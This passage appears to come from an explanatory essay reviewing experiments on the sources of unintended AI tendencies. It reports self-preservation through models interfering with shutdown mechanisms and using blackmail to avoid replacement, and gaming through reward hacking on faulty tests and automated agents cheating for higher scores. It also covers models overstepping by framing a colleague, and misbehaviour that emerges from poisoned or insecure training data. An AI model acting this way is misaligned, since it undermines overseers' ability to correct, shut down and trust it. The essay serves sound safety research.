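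Fourie's revision instead focuses on what surrounds the system. Developers should choose its goals carefully, limit what it can do and perhaps shorten its planning horizon, so that whatever it needs for its task is compatible with human oversight. A regulator could apply the same idea by checking which accounts, machines and money an AI system can access, and who can switch it off. These limits would remain after the system passed its tests.

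Developers who think they have corrected a fault may give the system more freedom than a limited set of tests can justify, while those who think a tendency is a feature may put up with one that retraining would have removed. Fourie says that treating the tendencies as features doesn't mean accepting harmful behaviour, but a company trying to meet a launch date might overlook that distinction.

A developer can do both. The milk robot's maker could train it to stop when its owner asks, give it a bank card with a limit of twenty pounds, and put the off switch where the robot can't reach it.

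## What do tests of current AI systems show about the source of unintended tendencies?

The milk robot's maker could judge how far to rely on retraining if she knew why the robot had hidden its off switch. If it learned to do so from a few bad training examples, she could remove them. If it worked out that it couldn't fetch milk while switched off, the next model would probably do the same. Researchers have begun to look for the sources of such tendencies in real AI systems by changing one thing at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

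Most of these experiments use language models, which are trained in several stages. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

### One model at sixteen stages

Bostrom's argument is about agents that pursue goals, so one might expect instrumental goals to appear mainly during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a test of whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue such goals.

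Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the test to copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at 16 stages of its training. The model's developers release many such copies. One copy came from just after fine-tuning and another from after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The other 14 came from reinforcement learning in which a program checked the model's work, for example by comparing its answer to a maths problem with the correct one.

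The test has 76 tasks, which cover a model's tendencies to evade shutdown, copy itself and hide unwanted behaviour, as well as three other tendencies. In one task, the model manages a five-day project, and a team member falls ill on the first day. The model has to write that day's report after reading in the prompt that the boss may replace it if he thinks the project will fail. Another model, GPT-4o, scores each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the tendency, and a response that scores 0.5 or more counts as showing it.

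After fine-tuning, the model showed one of these tendencies in 19 of the 76 tasks, or 25 per cent. The number rose to 29 after preference training and to 35 at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 9, or 12 per cent, in the final version.

The peak may be partly noise, since the copies just before and after it scored 34 and 38 per cent. The judging was also least reliable there. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of responses at the peak, little better than a coin toss, but on 88 per cent at the end. The final drop is better supported. Between fine-tuning and the final version, the tendency disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on 3. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the number of tasks showing the tendency also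 fell, from 27 to 17, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only the two ends of its training.

The limit on response length could explain some of the drop. The researchers capped each response at 1,024 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. If later copies reasoned at greater length, the cap may have cut off their answers before they reached a plan. The test also records what a model writes about an imaginary situation, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

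If the result holds, reinforcement learning does not always increase instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers to maths and coding problems gives it little direct incentive to gather resources or preserve itself. A model can solve such problems without doing either. Rewarding it for running a business for a year might have a different effect, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

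### Poisonous fish

Training a model on examples about one subject can change how it behaves on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. For example, they praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of the fine-tuning examples contained either. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o had the same architecture and pretraining as the ordinary one, so the difference came from the new examples.

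Adding good examples to harmful training data does not always prevent misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish. Every fish recipe contained something poisonous, and every other recipe was harmless. They then asked the model questions unrelated to cooking. It gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

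The effect was larger with insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. But when they asked the same questions and told the model to write its answers as text in the programming language Python, 22 per cent of the answers were misaligned with only 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture. Fine-tuning the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples didn't fully solve the problem either.

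The good examples seem to mask the tendency in ordinary conversation without removing it. A developer who asked only ordinary questions would think the tendency was gone. To find it, she would have to guess which details of a question resemble the bad examples, and she may not know that the model was trained on any.

The experiments are small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues say, and nobody would deliberately put thousands of poisonous recipes into a product's training data. But a few bad examples could easily get into a large training set by mistake, and the good examples around them would have the same masking effect.

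Examples can also teach a model to defend its own existence. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on short replies in which a model argues against shutdown because it would lose unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. The researchers tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios, each a conversation of up to eight turns with another model. In one conversation, the trained model argued clearly for its own survival, though it did not refuse or deceive anyone. This makes it more plausible that models pick up such arguments from human writing, as *Existential Indifference* suggests, but it doesn't show that ordinary models learned them that way, because the researchers deliberately trained these models on the arguments.

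### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models which learned to do this in coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by pretending to share their developers' aims and sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

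Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same thing with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then placed the models in situations where they could do harm. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. In another, a model working for a trading firm could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The cheating models behaved worse than models trained on a version of the problems that didn't allow cheating. However, cheating models whose training instructions had described cheating as acceptable scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

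Training rewarded cheating whether or not the instructions allowed it, so cheating alone can't explain the wider misbehaviour. In Sober's terms, there was selection for cheating, and the wider misbehaviour was a by-product that a different instruction could separate from the cheating.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents, such as an article on how reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when somebody argued against it. But after it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. Its combined misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

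Other documents did have the intended effect. About 19,000 described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and a model trained on these that then learned to cheat appealed to consequences much more often when asked ethical questions. Jose and Stastny think pretraining had already taught the model to associate reward hacking with being bad, and that documents can add an association more easily than they can break one. If they are right, unintended tendencies come partly from human writing, in which people who cheat at one thing are often dishonest in others. However, they tested only one model and one set of problems, and their documents were a very small amount of text compared with the pretraining data.

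Permission may also partly hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad examples together with an instruction that made the behaviour acceptable. The models then behaved well in ordinary conversations, but misbehaved when a prompt resembled that instruction, even if it said the opposite. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the models learned from their own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

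### Cheats that stay polite

Other models can learn to cheat without much wider misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated Anthropic's experiment with two OLMo models and two GPT-OSS models, all of which anyone can download. When the prompt described the ways to cheat, all four learned to do so in most of their runs, but the wider misbehaviour varied and barely increased in GPT-OSS-120B. The smaller OLMo model, when it had learned about cheating from artificial documents instead of the prompt, framed its colleague in 65 per cent of trials after one training run and in 39 per cent after another that differed only in its random seed.

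Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wider variety of coding tasks and left the models to discover the tricks themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Yet both models scored close to zero on the tests of wider misbehaviour that Anthropic had used, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test involving the monitoring system. It had done that before training too.

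Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to induce the misbehaviour. They told GPT-OSS in the strongest terms that cheating was evil while continuing to reward it for cheating, in case it came to see itself as a villain. It cheated a little less for a while and then cheated as before, with no other noticeable change. Both models can become misaligned, since both did when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples.

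In one of their tests, which is relevant to resource gathering, a model had to speed up a calculation and could try to get more processors than it was supposed to have. As training went on, it cheated more and more in this test, which it had not been trained on. But it also found shortcuts that the researchers hadn't expected, mainly doing the long calculations in advance, so the extra processors were useful but not necessary.

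Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a bad character. They admit that their training may have been too short or too weak, and nearly all of it concerned software. Still, the training's two effects are very different in Woodward's terms. Rewarding a model for cheating usually teaches it to cheat, whichever model it is. Whether it also frames its colleagues depends on the model, the text it was trained on, how the instructions describe cheating and, to some extent, luck.

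### A shutdown in the middle of a quiz

The shutdown experiments come closest to Omohundro's original worry. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 language models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they could finish. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly told not to.

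The models differed greatly in how often they resisted, so part of the source must lie in the models themselves. Making the instructions clearer also changed the results, and so did moving them. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their general rules. This surprised the researchers, and it is a problem for developers who rely on such rules.

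Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, looked more closely at the wording in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar setting for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model receives maths problems one at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that requesting the next one will shut the computer down. If the model requests it anyway, it can't submit its answers. They ran 1,000 trials of each version.

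| Instructions and timing | Model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates Gemini's resistance to shutdown, because anything except immediately asking for the next problem counted as a failure, including saving its work or trying to submit early. In the second version, however, some of the failures were attempts to disable the shutdown program.

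Two other models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, complied in all 500 trials that used the clearer instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. The model had two conflicting orders and hadn't been told which took priority.

Gemini may also have treated the task as a game. In 89 per cent of the failures in the second version, its written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. One of the investigators compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Many players would take the announcement as another puzzle.

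These results are strong evidence against the idea that Gemini values survival for its own sake, since a model that did would presumably have objected to being replaced. They are much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because Gemini had a task to protect only until it submitted its answers, and after that it complied every time. A reader made a similar objection in the discussion of the post. A co-author accepted that the model might be resisting to protect its task, but did not think this was evidence of a tendency that would carry over from one task to another.

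People in the discussion also disagreed about how reassuring the remedy is. If one sentence can put shutdown ahead of everything else, developers can write it. A reader argued that no one can list every unwanted means in advance, and that a model that allows shutdown may still do something else its users would hate. A defender of the post conceded that a vaguer instruction to obey the user's intent probably wouldn't have worked here, because the model couldn't tell what the intent was. Palisade Research, which ran the original experiments, had also tried clearer wording and still saw some resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested that wording in their own setting and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs.

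Some models resist and others don't, and those that do resist much more under some instructions than under others. As with the pine drawers in the damp cottage, we can't assign a fixed share of the behaviour to either the wording of the instructions or the model's weights.

An unfinished task doesn't explain every case. The same discussion cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic told models that a newer system would replace them. The models had no particular goal, and the newer system shared their priorities, yet most of them used blackmail to try to prevent the replacement. Some reasoned that their removal must be a mistake because they had served the company well, while others didn't believe the description of the new system. Anthropic could not say how much of this came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the setup. According to *The Logic of Machine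 Self-Preservation* (2026), Anthropic has not seen such blackmail outside the experiment.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* also reports Palisade's suggestion that resistance to shutdown comes partly from reinforcement learning on maths and coding. The OLMo results suggest otherwise, since OLMo showed fewer signs of instrumental goals after that training. But Palisade observed what models did with a computer, while InstrumentalEval judges what they write, and OLMo may also differ from the models Palisade tested. Running Palisade's experiment on all 16 copies of OLMo would test the suggestion more directly.

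*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions instead of giving it conflicting instructions. This seems a sensible way to test for a bias towards survival, although ordinary confusion could also make a model's answers inconsistent.

### Training the tendency away

If a tendency disappears after a short period of training, the architecture can't have determined it, because training leaves the architecture unchanged. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to remove ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and power seeking, from a small language model. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour, and built on whatever worked best. They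 couldn't see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

For power seeking, the researchers worked on Llama-3.2-3B, which they tested with InstrumentalEval and with text adventure games in which a player can gain power or hurt other characters. They kept some of the games back to check whether any improvement carried over to new ones. It did, and the same was true of the other nine behaviours. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When another AI system invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

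Most of the methods for reducing power seeking used preference training, and the agents built most of their training data from the small models' own answers. The models could therefore already produce the better behaviour, and training made it more common. This suggests that their power seeking was a tendency to choose one kind of answer over another rather than something they needed in order to work.

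Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers' best method for reducing deception closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers' ideas. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the comparison was hardly fair. The result is also better evidence of who can find a remedy than of what caused the deception.

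Removing the behaviour may have made the models somewhat worse at following precise instructions. All ten retrained models scored lower on this, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop alone was small enough to be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a drop in all ten. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their check could reliably detect only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points.

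Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, a problem that every product would face if developers continued to train it. The poisonous fish example is another reason for caution, because a model can pass new tests and still misbehave when a question resembles something in its earlier training. The invented situations make this less likely, but researchers can't test every cue that might trigger the misbehavior.

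The agents doing the research had some unwanted tendencies too. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The agents had to get high scores, and this was an easy way to try.

### What these experiments left alone

None of these studies varied how far ahead a model had learned to plan while keeping the rest of its training the same. This is the most important gap because, according to the philosophical arguments, self-preservation and resource gathering depend on how long a goal lasts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda came closest when they moved the shutdown to the end of the quiz, but their task took minutes and they didn't retrain the model. A better test would reward one copy of a model for finishing jobs that take an hour and another for finishing jobs that take a month, then give both the same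 notice of shutdown.

None of these studies changed the original pretraining. Jose and Stastny, and Golechha and colleagues, added documents afterwards, which is cheaper. To find out how much human stories about staying alive influence models' behavior, researchers would have to train two models from the beginning and leave those stories out of one. That would be expensive, and it would be hard to find all the stories.

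| Tendency | What researchers varied | Did it change? | What this suggests about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goals in written answers | Stage of training | Rose, then fell below where it started | Reinforcement learning doesn't always add to it; what it rewards may matter more |
| Wider misbehaviour after training on insecure code | Share of good examples | Nearly vanished in ordinary questions, returned with cues from training | Bad examples cause it, and good ones can mask it |
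| Wider misbehaviour after learning to cheat | Whether the instructions allowed cheating | Mostly disappeared, though the cheating continued | What the model associates with cheating |
| Wider misbehaviour after learning to cheat | Model and training tasks | Ranged from almost none to 65% of trials in one test | Not a general result of rewarding cheating |
| Resistance to shutdown | Wording and timing | Immediate compliance rose from 7% to 100% | A conflict between the task and the shutdown |
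| Resistance to shutdown | Model | Differed greatly | Partly the learned weights |
| Power seeking in games and written answers | A short period of further training | Fell, also in new games and larger models | Learned weights that training can change, not the architecture alone |
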